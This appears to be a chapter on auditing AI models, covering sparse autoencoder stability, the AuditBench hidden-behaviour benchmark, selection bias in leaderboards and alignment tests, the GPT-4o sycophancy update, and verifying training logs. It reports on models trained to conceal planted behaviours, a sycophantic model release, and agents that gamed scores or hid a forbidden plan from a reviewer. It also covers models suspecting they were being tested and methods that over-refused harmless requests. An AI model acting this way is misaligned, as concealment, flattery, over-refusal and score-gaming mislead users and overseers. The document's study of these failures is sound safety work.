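Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested how much the features a sparse autoencoder learns depend on chance. They trained pairs of sparse autoencoders on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random seed. They matched each feature with its closest counterpart in the other autoencoder and counted the pair as shared if their encoder directions and their decoder directions each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

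Sparse autoencoders for Pythia 160M, a small language model, shared 42% of about 33,000 features. Those for Llama 3 8B shared 30% of 131,000. Even among nine autoencoders for Pythia, about 35% of the features in each appeared in none of the others.

Many of the features that were not shared were still easy to interpret. For example, one sparse autoencoder had a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its label predicted well where it would activate. The closest match in the autoencoder trained with the other seed responded to small groups of characters inside longer words. An auditor who had used the other seed would have seen no sign of the first feature.

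Overlap between seeds depended heavily on the settings. It fell when Paulo and Belrose increased the number of features or let more of them be active at once, and it rose with longer training. The original version, which uses a penalty, was more stable than TopK. Earlier studies found that over 90% of features were shared in GPT-2, but they used the original version and fewer features.

Paulo and Belrose also learned that Google DeepMind had used the same seed to initialise every sparse autoencoder in its public Gemma Scope collection. Another team had used that collection to match features between neighbouring layers, and Paulo and Belrose think their success probably depended on the shared seed. This is a good reason for an auditor to ask for the autoencoders' training record as well as the model's.

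*Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports an even stronger effect of sparsity. After training on a billion tokens, about 64% of features were stable across seeds when 64 could be active at once, 56% when 128 could, and almost none when 256 could. Six statistics from a single run also predicted which features would be stable, ranking a stable feature above an unstable one about 87% of the time. If this holds for other models, an auditor could identify features likely to be unstable without training several sparse autoencoders.

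### Whether the unstable features matter

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) give a more optimistic reply in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 sparse autoencoders on GPT-2, each with about 16,000 features and 64 active at once. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, but most features reappeared in either almost all of them or almost none.

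The researchers compared the groups' importance by removing some features and measuring how well the rest rebuilt GPT-2's activations and predicted the next token. Removing stable features did much more damage, even though the researchers removed four times as many unstable features to allow for how rarely those activate. The unstable features also tended to respond to superficial patterns. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their labels and 11% of the stable features' labels.

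Although individual unstable features did not reappear, together they covered much the same space in every run. Similarly, two surveyors who use differently rotated axes will record different coordinates for the same field. Gerasimov and colleagues think much of the instability is of this kind. If so, an auditor could trust a statement about the whole group of directions more than one about a single feature.

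They also pooled the features from several seeds, removed duplicates and built a new sparse autoencoder from the features most likely to reappear. After brief further training, it rebuilt the activations almost as well as an ordinary one. This seems a sensible way for an auditor to make the features they inspect depend less on chance.

The reply is less reassuring for rare behaviour, because Gerasimov and colleagues measured importance as an average over ordinary text. The features they found unimportant are also the ones that activate least. A feature that matters only when a model is about to deceive someone would barely change that average, just as rare failures barely change average loss. An auditor who discards unstable features may discard this feature too.

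A stable, readable feature could still come from the text rather than from anything the model learned. Heap and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on transformers with random, untrained weights and still obtained plausible labels. Repeating the analysis on an untrained copy of the model is therefore a useful control. If a similar feature appears in that copy, the original feature is poor evidence about training.

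### Searching for planted behaviours

The most direct test of an auditing tool is to hide a known behaviour in a model and see whether an investigator using it finds the behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues built AuditBench for this purpose. They gave Llama 3.3 70B Instruct one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations about AI safety, or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions.

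The researchers planted each of 14 behaviours in two ways. One was to fine-tune the model on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. The other used 40,000 invented documents describing a model with that behaviour. The resulting models often disclosed the behaviour when asked, so the researchers trained them not to, using two methods. The simpler method used only examples of good concealment, while the stricter one, called KTO, also penalised disclosing the behaviour. They made one model for each combination of behaviour, planting method and concealment method, 56 in total.

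The investigator was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model. It examined each model 16 times with each tool and then made ten guesses. Another language model counted the attempt as a success if any of the ten was right.

| Tools available to the investigator | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, and having the model continue plain text, with many prompts written by a helper model | 58.0% |
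| Chat, and having the model write the user's messages, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Chat, and supplying the start of the model's answer, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Chat, and any one of these three techniques without a helper model | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Chat, and summaries from Petri, an automated testing program | 30.9% |
| Chat, and changing activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

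Tools that looked inside the model sometimes beat ordinary chat, but the best tools overall did not look inside it. Those that did included sparse autoencoders, changes to the activations, and "activation oracles", which are language models trained to describe another model's activations in words.

Sparse autoencoders helped little on average, but they made a difference in some cases. One model gave sceptical answers about AI regulation when a conversation turned to specific laws. The investigator found this in one of 16 attempts with chat alone, and in eight with a sparse autoencoder, which showed features related to regulation and criticism of government. It succeeded in 14 attempts with activation oracles, and in 15 with two of the tools that used a helper model.

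### Why useful evidence often went to waste

A tool could produce the right evidence without helping the investigator. One model cheated on programming tests by writing the expected answers into its code. The sparse autoencoder showed features about the input and output formats of programming problems, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. The investigator also ignored some tools, and in two-thirds of the attempts where it could have the model continue plain text, it never did.

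Other tools distracted the investigator. When the researchers changed activations to make models more honest, the models often reported faults they did not have, and the investigator pursued these false leads. Sheshadri and colleagues expect agents to make better use of the evidence as they improve. Results from a small model like Haiku may therefore understate what a better investigator could do with the same tools.

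### The effect of how a behaviour was trained in

The investigator's success rate depended heavily on how the researchers had trained each model. Averaged across tools, it was 51.3% on models trained on documents with the simpler concealment and 22.2% on models trained on conversations with the stricter concealment.

The ranking of tools changed too. On the document-trained models with simpler concealment, tools for inspecting the model's internals raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. With the stricter concealment, the investigator did worse with these tools than with chat alone, by 3.5 points for models trained on documents and 3.8 for models trained on conversations. In the hardest group, nine of the 12 tools did worse than chat alone, and none improved on it by more than 2.1 points.

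Plain-text continuation works on document-trained models probably because it resembles their training. A model that learned a behaviour from documents may reveal it when asked to write one. An auditor who knew from the search record which kind of data the developer used could choose tools to match.

Sheshadri and colleagues varied the data and the concealment but kept the other training settings fixed. They trained in every behaviour with one pass through the data, a learning rate of 0.00002 and batches of eight, updating only a small set of added weights. In the fine-tuning experiments described earlier, longer training brought back misalignment through different internal features. The AuditBench success rates might therefore change with longer training or full fine-tuning, even for the same 14 behaviours.

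### From planted behaviours to unplanned ones

Researchers can use a planted behaviour to expose a weak tool because they know what the tool should find. If it misses a simple planted preference, an auditor has little reason to believe it would find a similar one that arose by accident. The same reasoning applies to tools that developers use to choose between models.

Finding a planted behaviour is weaker evidence that an auditing tool works than finding an unplanned one. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that narrow fine-tuning changes a small and readable part of a model, whereas an unplanned behaviour might develop throughout training and be spread more widely. The best tool can also depend on the behaviour. Methods that don't require access to a model's internals did best in AuditBench, but in another study Sheshadri and colleagues mention, investigators without that access could not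 identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests.

The investigator in AuditBench also had an easier task than a real auditor. It could correctly assume that every model had a hidden behaviour, and it could make nine wrong guesses without penalty. The success rates therefore don't show how often it would wrongly flag a harmless model.

A rough calculation shows how much a clean result is worth. Suppose that an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden behaviour, and uses a method that never raises a false alarm. If the method would find the behaviour 58% of the time, a clean result lowers the chance to

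$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.42}{0.1 \times 0.42 + 0.9} \approx 4.5\%$$

If it would find the behaviour only 22% of the time, the chance falls to 8%. For an unplanned behaviour, nobody knows which of these detection rates is closer to the real rate, or whether the real rate is lower than both.

An auditor can reduce this uncertainty by planting behaviours in some copies of the model and leaving others unaltered. The altered copies should differ in their training data, length of training and learning rate, and the person who runs the tools should not know which copies are unaltered. A tool that finds the behaviours in all the altered copies and raises few false alarms on the others deserves more trust than one that has succeeded with only one training setup.

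## Judging a test that was also used to choose the model

The earlier calculations of how much evidence a clean test result provides assumed that the model wasn't chosen for that result, but developers often choose models for that reason. If a developer runs a test on twenty candidates and releases one that passes, an auditor has less reason to trust the pass, because the search keeps candidates that passed by luck along with good ones.

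### How much luck adds to the winner's score

Suppose 100 candidates are equally good, and each measured score differs from the true value by a random error with a standard deviation of 1 point. The largest of 100 such errors averages 2.5 points, so the winner looks about 2.5 points better than it is.

| Equally good candidates | Average inflation of the winner's score |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.6 points |
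| 10 | 1.5 points |
| 27 | 2.0 points |
| 100 | 2.5 points |
| 1,000 | 3.2 points |

The inflation grows slowly with the number of candidates but in proportion to the error. If the error comes from having too few test questions, four times as many would halve the inflation.

Candidates usually differ in quality as well. If their true scores have a standard deviation of $\tau$ and the measurement error has one of $\sigma$, and both follow a bell curve, the real share of the winner's lead over the average candidate is on average

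$$\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}$$

If true quality and test noise each have a standard deviation of 1 point across candidates, the top scorer of 100 will appear to be about 3.5 points better than the average candidate but will really be about 1.8 points better. For Jordan's image classifiers, the same calculation implies that only about 5% of a winning seed's lead was real.

### The Chatbot Arena dispute

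Chatbot Arena is a website where people ask two anonymous language models a question and vote for the better answer. The site converts the votes into a score for each model. A model that leads another by $d$ points should win a share $1/(1+10^{-d/400})$ of the votes between them, which is 64% for a lead of 100 points.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that some companies had tested many unreleased variants on Chatbot Arena and published a score only for the one they preferred. Meta had 27 private variants there shortly before it released its Llama 4 models, or 43 counting a separate leaderboard for models that read images. Google had 10. Several of the researchers disclose that they work for Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard.

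It is harder to say how much this raised anyone's score. The paper reports two simulated gains, about 100 points from 10 variants and about 50 points from 20. By the arithmetic above, the first requires scores with a standard deviation of about 65 points and the second only about 27, so the estimated gain depends almost entirely on the assumed spread.

Singh and colleagues got firmer evidence by submitting two identical copies of a small Cohere model to the real site. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. The margins of error were about 21 points each way, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 11. Publishing the better of two identical copies would therefore add about 6 points on average, and publishing the best of 27 about 22. They also submitted two versions of a larger model, both finalists for release, which scored 1097 and 1059 with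 nine models between them.

LMArena, which runs the site, disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It called the spread in the researchers' simulation arbitrary and estimated the real effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. It also pointed out that the two identical copies had overlapping margins of error, so the gap between them was ordinary noise. This is correct, but it doesn't answer the complaint, because a company that publishes the best of many scores is exploiting that noise.

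LMArena says that any company may test as many variants as the site has room for, under a policy public since March 2024, and that helping companies find their best model is a good thing. The last point is fair when the variants really differ. LMArena's main defence is that the bias fades as new users vote. How fast it fades depends on whether the old votes still count towards the score. If the published score averages 2,000 votes that helped to pick the winner with 2,000 fresh ones, half of the inflation remains. A score based only on the fresh votes would have none. LMArena promised that if a company tested more than 10 variants in parallel, the score would be marked as provisional until it had 2,000 fresh votes.

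Willison (2025), a software developer, complained in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* that the operator's first short reply did not address cherry-picking. He wanted a footnote for each leading model giving the number of variants its maker had tested and all their scores. Singh and colleagues also want every score published, and they want a limit on private variants, for example three at a time. A complete search record would give an auditor the same information about variants and scores. Willison also recalls that the Llama 4 model at the top of the leaderboard was not the one Meta released, and correcting for the number of variants cannot fix that problem.

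Frequent testing can also give a company training data, because its models receive the users' questions. Singh and colleagues fine-tuned a model on mixtures with and without data from the site. Its win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed set of similar questions, rose from 23.5% without the data to 49.9% when the data made up 70% of the mixture. LMArena replied that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses a language model as judge, so the result may not carry over to human voters. The result still gives an auditor a reason to ask what a developer kept from earlier rounds of testing.

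### Retraining until a model passes an alignment test

An alignment test checks whether a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. The result is often a pass or a fail, and repeated use affects these tests differently than it affects a leaderboard.

Suppose that 10% of a developer's training ideas produce an aligned model, and that a test gives the right answer for 90% of aligned models and 90% of misaligned ones. Out of 100 ideas, 10 produce aligned models, of which 9 pass. The other 90 produce misaligned models, of which 9 also pass. A model that passes therefore has a 50% chance of being aligned.

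A developer could use this test only at the end of training, discard any model that fails, and start again with another idea picked at random. The model that passes is a random draw from all the models that would pass, so its chance of being aligned is still 50%. Since 18% of models pass, the developer needs 1/0.18, or about 5.6, training runs on average.

The developer could instead add a term to the training loss that penalizes failing the test. Gradient descent would tend toward a small change to the weights that avoids the penalty. If a misaligned model that fails is always close to a misaligned model that passes, training will reach the one that passes. Nearly every model would then pass, and the chance that a passing model is aligned would be 10%, the same as if there had been no test. The penalty in the BLOCK-EM experiment eventually failed in a similar way.

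The general rule is Bayes' theorem, which is easiest to use with odds:

$$\frac{P(\text{aligned}\mid\text{pass})}{P(\text{misaligned}\mid\text{pass})} = \frac{P(\text{aligned})}{P(\text{misaligned})}\times\frac{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{aligned})}{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{misaligned})}$$

In the example, the odds before the test are 1 to 9 and the last fraction is 0.9/0.1 = 9, so the odds after a pass are even. The table varies the assumptions for a developer who only resamples.

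| Ideas that work | Tests the model must pass | Chance that a passing model is aligned | Average runs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | One test that is right 90% of the time | 50% | 5.6 |
| 10% | Two such tests with independent errors | 90% | 11.1 |
| 10% | Two such tests, where the second merely repeats the first result half of the time | 63% | 7.4 |
| 10% | Two such tests that always agree | 50% | 5.6 |
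| 1% | One weak test that 90% of aligned and 45% of misaligned models pass | 2% | 2.2 |

A second test adds a lot of evidence if it fails for different reasons from the first, but none if it makes the same mistakes. Two sets of written questions graded by the same language model probably share many errors. The 90% figure is also optimistic, since the investigator in AuditBench missed over 40% of planted behaviours even with its best tool.

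### Objections to the resampling argument

Developers use each failure to choose what to try next. They read the model's answers, guess what went wrong and change the data or the settings. Each change may remove the misalignment or only the symptom the test detects. If this feedback raises the share of misaligned models that pass from 10% to 30%, a model that passes has a 25% chance of being aligned. If it raises the share to 90%, that chance falls to 10%, the same as with the training penalty.

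People disagree about how much using a test to choose a model weakens the test as evidence. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* recommends developing detection methods that either lead to behavioural evidence or are robust enough for developers to iterate against. A reader asked whether iterating against a method is different from optimising against it. One difference is the amount of information involved. A pass or fail gives the developer at most one bit per run, while gradient descent receives a number for every weight at every step. In ordinary machine learning, too, developers overfit validation data far less than training data. So testing at the end is probably safer than training on the test, but a developer who studies thousands of failed answers between runs gets much more than one bit and loses some of that advantage.

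Ideas also tend to fail together, because the same people think of them, often within one theory of what makes a model safe, and the resulting runs may differ in only a few hyperparameters. Suppose there is a 50% chance that 20% of a developer's ideas work and a 50% chance that none do. The average is still 10%, and if the first run passes, the chance that it is aligned is still 50%. But if the first pass comes after ten failures, the chance is only 19%, because ten failures make it more likely that none of the ideas work. Averaged over searches of every length, the chance is 35%. An auditor who hears only that the released model passed can't tell these cases apart, so the evidence should include the number of failures.

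Repeating only the safety training to save compute makes this worse. If Chang and colleagues' results are typical, ten repeats on the same pretrained model are much closer to one independent attempt than to ten.

Another objection is that no alignment test is entirely separate from training. Developers already reward models for honest and harmless answers, and the internet text that models train on may describe the tests. Training on a test could also be the better choice if it makes more models aligned. Suppose it raises the share of aligned models from 10% to 30%, but also raises the share of misaligned models that pass to 30%, while 90% of aligned models still pass. The chance that a passing model is aligned is then 56%, up from 50%. But if every model passes, the chance is only 30%. Such training might do the most good early on, before a model is capable enough to fool the test.

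This objection seems right about how to build a model, and it rules out a blanket ban on training with alignment tests. But it doesn't help an auditor much. Once a developer has trained on a test, the auditor can't tell from a pass whether the training made the model aligned or only taught it to pass, and needs a different test to find out.

Large runs are also expensive. A developer who can afford only two has a 67% chance (0.82²) of seeing both fail, and will then be tempted to release a model that failed or to train on the test after all. It may be better to first run a good test on many small models and drop the ideas that tend to fail. This assumes that the small models behave enough like the large one.

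### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, within days of releasing it. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning it tried to please users at the expense of honesty or their interests. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

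OpenAI's longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes how the update came to be released. OpenAI tests many small changes to training separately and combines those that help into one model. This update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory of past conversations and fresher data. One of them added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

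| Check before release | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated tests, including tests of behaviour | Generally good |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the model |
| Hands-on testing by OpenAI's experts | Some felt that its behaviour was slightly off |
| Test for sycophancy | Not part of the release process |

OpenAI had to choose between the measurements and the experts' impressions, and released the update because users had liked it. It has since called this the wrong decision. The release began on 24 April. By Sunday 27 April it was clear that something was wrong, so OpenAI changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version the next day.

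The user trial was weak evidence because OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it had just trained the model on a reward built from the same kind of rating. A model that had learned to win approval by flattery would score well on both the reward and the trial. In the terms of the table above, the trial's errors were correlated with the reward's. A larger trial would have measured users' approval more precisely without showing that flattery was the reason for it.

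The experts' impressions were vague, and some testers worried more about tone and style than about sycophancy. But these impressions were the only one of the three checks that didn't depend on a score. OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, to let behavioural problems block a release even when the measurements look good, and to give more weight to hands-on testing. An auditor reviewing a similar decision should ask which warnings the developer overruled, and whether the evidence that outweighed them came from the same source as the training signal.

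### An automated search for alignment fixes

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes a much larger search, in which AI agents at Anthropic looked for training methods that make other models safer. The search is a useful case for auditors because the researchers decided in advance which tests it could use.

The researchers chose ten kinds of failure, such as deception, sycophancy and compliance with disguised harmful requests, and a small open model that showed each one. For each failure, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one processor, received its scores and tried again. The agents shared their results, so the search had a great deal of feedback. It produced roughly 150 scored methods per failure.

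The selection score combined three to five benchmarks. For each one, the researchers calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score the method had closed:

$$\text{closed} = \frac{\text{score}-\text{baseline}}{1-\text{baseline}}$$

An improvement from 0.4 to 0.7 closes half of the gap between 0.4 and 1. The overall score was the geometric mean of the fractions closed on each benchmark, which is zero if any benchmark fails to improve. A method that closes 60% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third would score 40% with an ordinary average but 0 with the geometric mean.

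Several checks lay outside the agents' reach:

| Check | How the researchers used it |
|---|---|
| A held-out benchmark for each failure, which the agents never saw | To choose among the leading methods |
| Petri, in which a language model invents scenarios and talks with the model under test | As the final test, with no selection |
| A model 1.8 to 4.7 times as large | To see whether the chosen method still worked |

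Chen and colleagues point out that once they had used the held-out benchmark to choose a method, it became validation data, which left Petri as the test. Many developers would still have called both of them held-out tests.

For each of the ten failures, the method with the best selection score beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark. The researchers did not use that benchmark to pick these methods, so the comparison is fair. The methods they finally chose also beat the untrained models under Petri for almost every failure and conversation length, and the gains persisted in the larger models.

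Searching against a single benchmark gave very different results. One team of agents worked only on a benchmark for prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the material it is processing. The winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. On two other benchmarks for the same failure, it widened the gap by 11.9% on one and closed 2.0% of it on the other. Three more teams, each working on a different benchmark of harmful requests, trained and scored 453 methods in total. Every team improved on its own benchmark, but the average change for each team's winning method on benchmarks the team had not seen was within 0.03 of zero.

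A method could succeed by refusing everything. On a benchmark called StrongREJECT, the methods that the researchers rejected for refusing too many harmless requests closed 95.2% of the gap, compared with 43.1% for those they accepted. So if a developer reports a large gain on one safety benchmark after a long search, there is good reason to suspect that the gain is specific to that benchmark.

The top scores on each leaderboard are also too high. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the best of about 150 noisy scores is biased upwards. The benchmarks averaged about 200 examples each, so the score of a model that gets half of them right has a standard deviation of 3.5 points. If all 150 methods were equally good and their errors independent, the winner's score would be about 9 points too high on a single benchmark, and less on an average of several.

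The Petri results are consistent with this, though they don't prove it. For two failures, the researchers tested methods from different parts of the ranking. Petri's judge, another language model, scores behaviour from 1 to 10, and lower is safer.

| Place in the ranking | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Near the bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| About a tenth of the way up | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| About halfway up | 5.4 | 2.5 |
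| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Almost all the improvement came in the lower half of the ranking. Chen and colleagues suggest that the benchmarks or the small models may have reached their limits, or that the gains continue too slowly to detect with four methods per failure. The results would look the same if much of the difference between the leading methods were luck.

Some agents tried to exploit that luck. The researchers found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of those an agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a better score. One agent reasoned that it was "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Others built training data that imitated a benchmark, or hid a forbidden plan from the program that reviewed it. Only one of the 39 attempts, a lucky rerun, reached the top three of its leaderboard. Human developers do much the same when they try several seeds and keep the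 best, which Bethard recommends and few people would call cheating.

A check that every released method must pass can also be falsely reassuring. Chen and colleagues disqualified methods that clearly harmed general abilities, yet scores on a test of following instructions fell for all ten reported methods, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. With 200 questions, the check could detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. They acknowledge that it rules out a collapse but doesn't show that abilities are unchanged.

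The final test also has limits. Petri's scenarios were new, but the researchers designed them to provoke the same kind of failure as the benchmarks. A method that stops a model from lying under pressure might not stop it from lying on instruction, which the researchers treat as a separate mechanism. Anthropic describes Petri as only a proxy for misalignment in real use, and nobody tested whether the gains would last through extensive further training on other tasks.

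In a later experiment, an agent based on Claude Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 and used their Petri scores to choose among them. The best result was 65%, compared with 72% for the released model after Anthropic's full alignment training. Because the 65% was selected as the highest score, an auditor should expect it to be somewhat too high. Petri was the final test in the earlier experiment and the selection score in this one, and an auditor who read only "evaluated with Petri" would not know how it had been used.

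### Keeping some tests unused

Developers should reserve some alignment tests before the search begins and hide the results, and preferably the questions, from everyone who makes training decisions. Chen and colleagues used the operating system to block the agents' access to the held-out data, which is safer than asking people or agents not to look.

For every other test, the developer should count how often someone saw a result and could have acted on it. The count matters more when each result influences the next attempt. Take a test of $n$ independently drawn questions, each marked right or wrong, and suppose that the search could have ended with any of $M$ models. With 95% confidence, the measured score of whichever one the developer chose lies within

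$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2M/0.05)}{2n}}$$

of its true score. If the developer fixes 100 candidates in advance, $M$ is 100. If the developer follows a fixed plan and receives only a pass or a fail after each run, every sequence of results could lead to a different final model. After $k$ results there are up to $2^k$ of them. For a test of 1,000 questions, the guaranteed margins are:

| Earlier use of the test | Margin of error |
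|---|---|
| None | 4.3 points |
| 100 candidates, all fixed in advance | 6.4 points |
| 10 results, each used to plan the next run | 7.3 points |
| 100 results, each used to plan the next run | 19 points |

These are worst cases, and the real error will usually be much smaller. But they show why "we ran the test 100 times" can describe either a modest problem or a serious one. Developers who see exact scores or read the answers get more information than a pass or fail result provides, so the guarantee is weaker still.

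The final judgement should rest on a test that was not used to choose the model, and an outside body can supply one. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes how the UK's AI Security Institute did this for four models, including an unreleased version of Claude Opus 4.5. The models acted as research assistants inside an AI company and had opportunities to sabotage safety research. The testers found no sabotage, though two of the models often refused to help.

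An outside test can share the weaknesses of the developer's own. Souly and colleagues built their test on Petri and used a Claude model to run the scenarios, so if a developer had also used Petri to select its model, the two tests might share some errors. Their test covered a limited set of situations, and the models sometimes suspected they were being tested. The unreleased Opus mentioned this possibility in 12.7% of cases without written reasoning and 17.1% with it. A misaligned model that recognises tests could pass an unfamiliar one the same way it passed the developer's.

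If the model fails the reserved test and the developer retrains it, that test becomes part of the search. The next version needs another unused test, so a developer who expects three attempts should set aside at least three tests, with different kinds of scenario and different judges. If no unused tests are left, the auditor can still report the result of a used one, along with how many models failed it.

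## Checking that the reported training produced the model

Much of what an auditor can infer about a tuned model depends on the developer's account of the final training run. If the reported learning rate or data are wrong, any predictions and reruns based on them will be wrong too. An auditor can test the account by repeating parts of the run and checking whether this produces the same weights.

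### Repeating parts of a run

Each training step starts from the weights that the previous step produced. Someone who has those weights, the same examples and the same settings can therefore repeat any stretch of a run without repeating what came before it. This is called re-execution, and it has four steps:

1. During the run, the developer saves checkpoints at regular intervals, which divide the run into segments. Each checkpoint must include the optimiser's internal state as well as the weights, because Adam's next step depends on its running averages.
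2. The developer computes a hash of every checkpoint and of the ordered data, code, configuration and seed, and gives the hashes to the auditor. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file. With a good hash function, nobody can feasibly produce a different file with the same fingerprint, so the developer can't swap the files later.
3. After the run, the auditor picks some segments at random.
4. For each one, the developer hands over the files. The auditor checks their hashes, trains from the starting checkpoint to the end of the segment, and compares the weights with the next checkpoint.

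The auditor should also confirm that the first checkpoint follows from the recorded seed and that the last contains the released model's weights. Otherwise the log could be genuine but belong to another model.

Suppose that a run has 1,000 segments and the developer misreported 10 of them. If the auditor repeats 100 at random, the chance of missing all 10 is

$$\frac{900}{1000}\times\frac{899}{999}\times\dots\times\frac{891}{991}\approx 0.35$$

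so the auditor finds at least one with a probability of about 65%. The table gives the same probability for other cases.

| Misreported segments | Auditor repeats 100 | Auditor repeats 300 | Auditor repeats 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 30% | 50% |
| 3 | 27% | 66% | 88% |
| 10 | 65% | 97% | 99.9% |
| 50 | 99.6% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Repeating 100 segments takes a tenth of the original run's compute, which is still a lot for a large model. The checkpoints also take a lot of storage. Each one holds every weight and the two averages Adam keeps for it, so at four bytes per number, a checkpoint of a model with 7 billion weights takes 84 gigabytes, and 1,000 checkpoints take 84 terabytes.

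Random checks can detect widespread misreporting but often miss a short, important change. In the fine-tuning experiments on risky financial advice, about 300 updates were enough to produce broad misalignment. If each segment has 100 updates, those 300 updates fill only three segments, and a random check of 100 segments would miss all three 73% of the time. An auditor should always repeat the last few segments and any that contain a restart or a jump in the loss, and choose the rest at random.

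### Why the weights don't match exactly

Faithfully repeating the training often gives slightly different weights, especially on different hardware. Computers round numbers, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. Suppose a processor keeps three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010.

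Real processors keep more digits, but a single unit in a network may add up thousands of products. Graphics processors split such a sum into parts and compute the parts at the same time. Different types of processor split the sum differently, and some programs add the parts in whatever order they finish, so even the same machine can give two answers for the same sum.

These differences can grow during training. If a relative difference of one in ten million grew by 1% with every update, it would be 0.2% after 1,000 updates and 82% after 1,600. Re-execution limits this growth because every segment starts again from a recorded checkpoint. Shorter segments leave less time for differences to grow but require more storage.

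The simplest solution is a tolerance. The auditor accepts a segment if

$$d\big(w_{i+1},\ g(w_i,x_i)\big)\le r$$

where $w_i$ and $w_{i+1}$ are the recorded weights at its start and end, $x_i$ the data, $g$ the training calculation, $d$ a measure of distance and $r$ the tolerance. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) gives this rule in a formal definition of a training log.

To choose the tolerance $r$, the auditor can repeat a few segments on several types of processor and set $r$ slightly above the largest difference between the resulting weights. The tolerance must also be small compared with how far the weights normally move in a segment. If repetitions differ by 0.001 and a segment moves the weights by 0.5, a tolerance of 0.002 is strict. With a tolerance of 0.5, the auditor would accept a segment in which no training took place.

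Another solution, described in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024), is to control the rounding. The developer calculates with more digits than the final result needs and rounds the intermediate results, which removes most of the small differences between processors. But two processors might still compute 2.4999 and 2.5001, which round to 2 and 3, so the developer records which way such borderline values were rounded and the auditor's program rounds them the same way. This method reproduced training exactly on three types of graphics processor, for an image classifier with 23 million weights and a language model with 117 million. The auditor then doesn't have to allow for small differences, but the developer must plan for the audit before training starts.

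### Proof-of-learning

Jia and colleagues' *Proof-of-Learning* (2021) popularised the idea of a training log that someone else can check. The log records the model's states during training, the data points that produced each state, signatures of those data points, and other information such as the hyperparameters, architecture and optimiser. Jia and colleagues wanted checking the log to take less computation than training the model. They also wanted the log to be small, ideally the same size however long the run. The 84-terabyte log with full checkpoints falls well short of that ideal.

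Proof-of-learning was meant for disputes over who owns a model and for customers who pay someone else to train one. Both uses require showing that somebody did the training. An auditor needs to know whether the developer did it with the stated data and settings.

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, came closer to this. One of their checks relies on a model temporarily doing better on examples it has just trained on. An auditor can measure a checkpoint's loss on the batches that the developer lists immediately before it, and on similar batches listed for later. If the loss is no lower on the earlier batches, the developer may not have used them at that point. The check takes little compute because the auditor runs the model without training it.

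They also proposed a way for developers to commit to a seed in advance. This matters for a tuned model because otherwise the developer could train with several seeds and choose which run to report.

Researchers have since shown that a log can pass checks of this kind without being the model's true history.

### Proofs that keep the data and weights secret

Developers may refuse to let an auditor re-run the training because the auditor would see their data and weights. A zero-knowledge proof of training is meant to avoid this. The developer commits to the data and weights without disclosing them, then produces a mathematical proof that the stated training steps, run on that data, produce those weights. The auditor can check the proof without repeating the training or learning anything else about the data or weights.

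The main obstacle is the time needed to produce the proof. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh et al., 2024) reports taking about 15 minutes to prove one training step for an image classifier with 10 million weights, on a batch of 16 images. At that speed, a run of 100,000 steps would take almost three years to prove. Newer systems may be much faster, so an auditor should ask how long the proof would take for a model of the size being audited. The proofs also usually work with whole numbers, so a developer may have to change the training arithmetic to match.

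### What a correct log leaves open

If every segment passes the check, the auditor has good evidence that these settings, data and seed could have produced these weights, but doesn't learn how the developer chose the run. In the earlier example of 72 runs, re-executing the shipped model's training would give the same result whether the developer had trained one model, 72 or 720.

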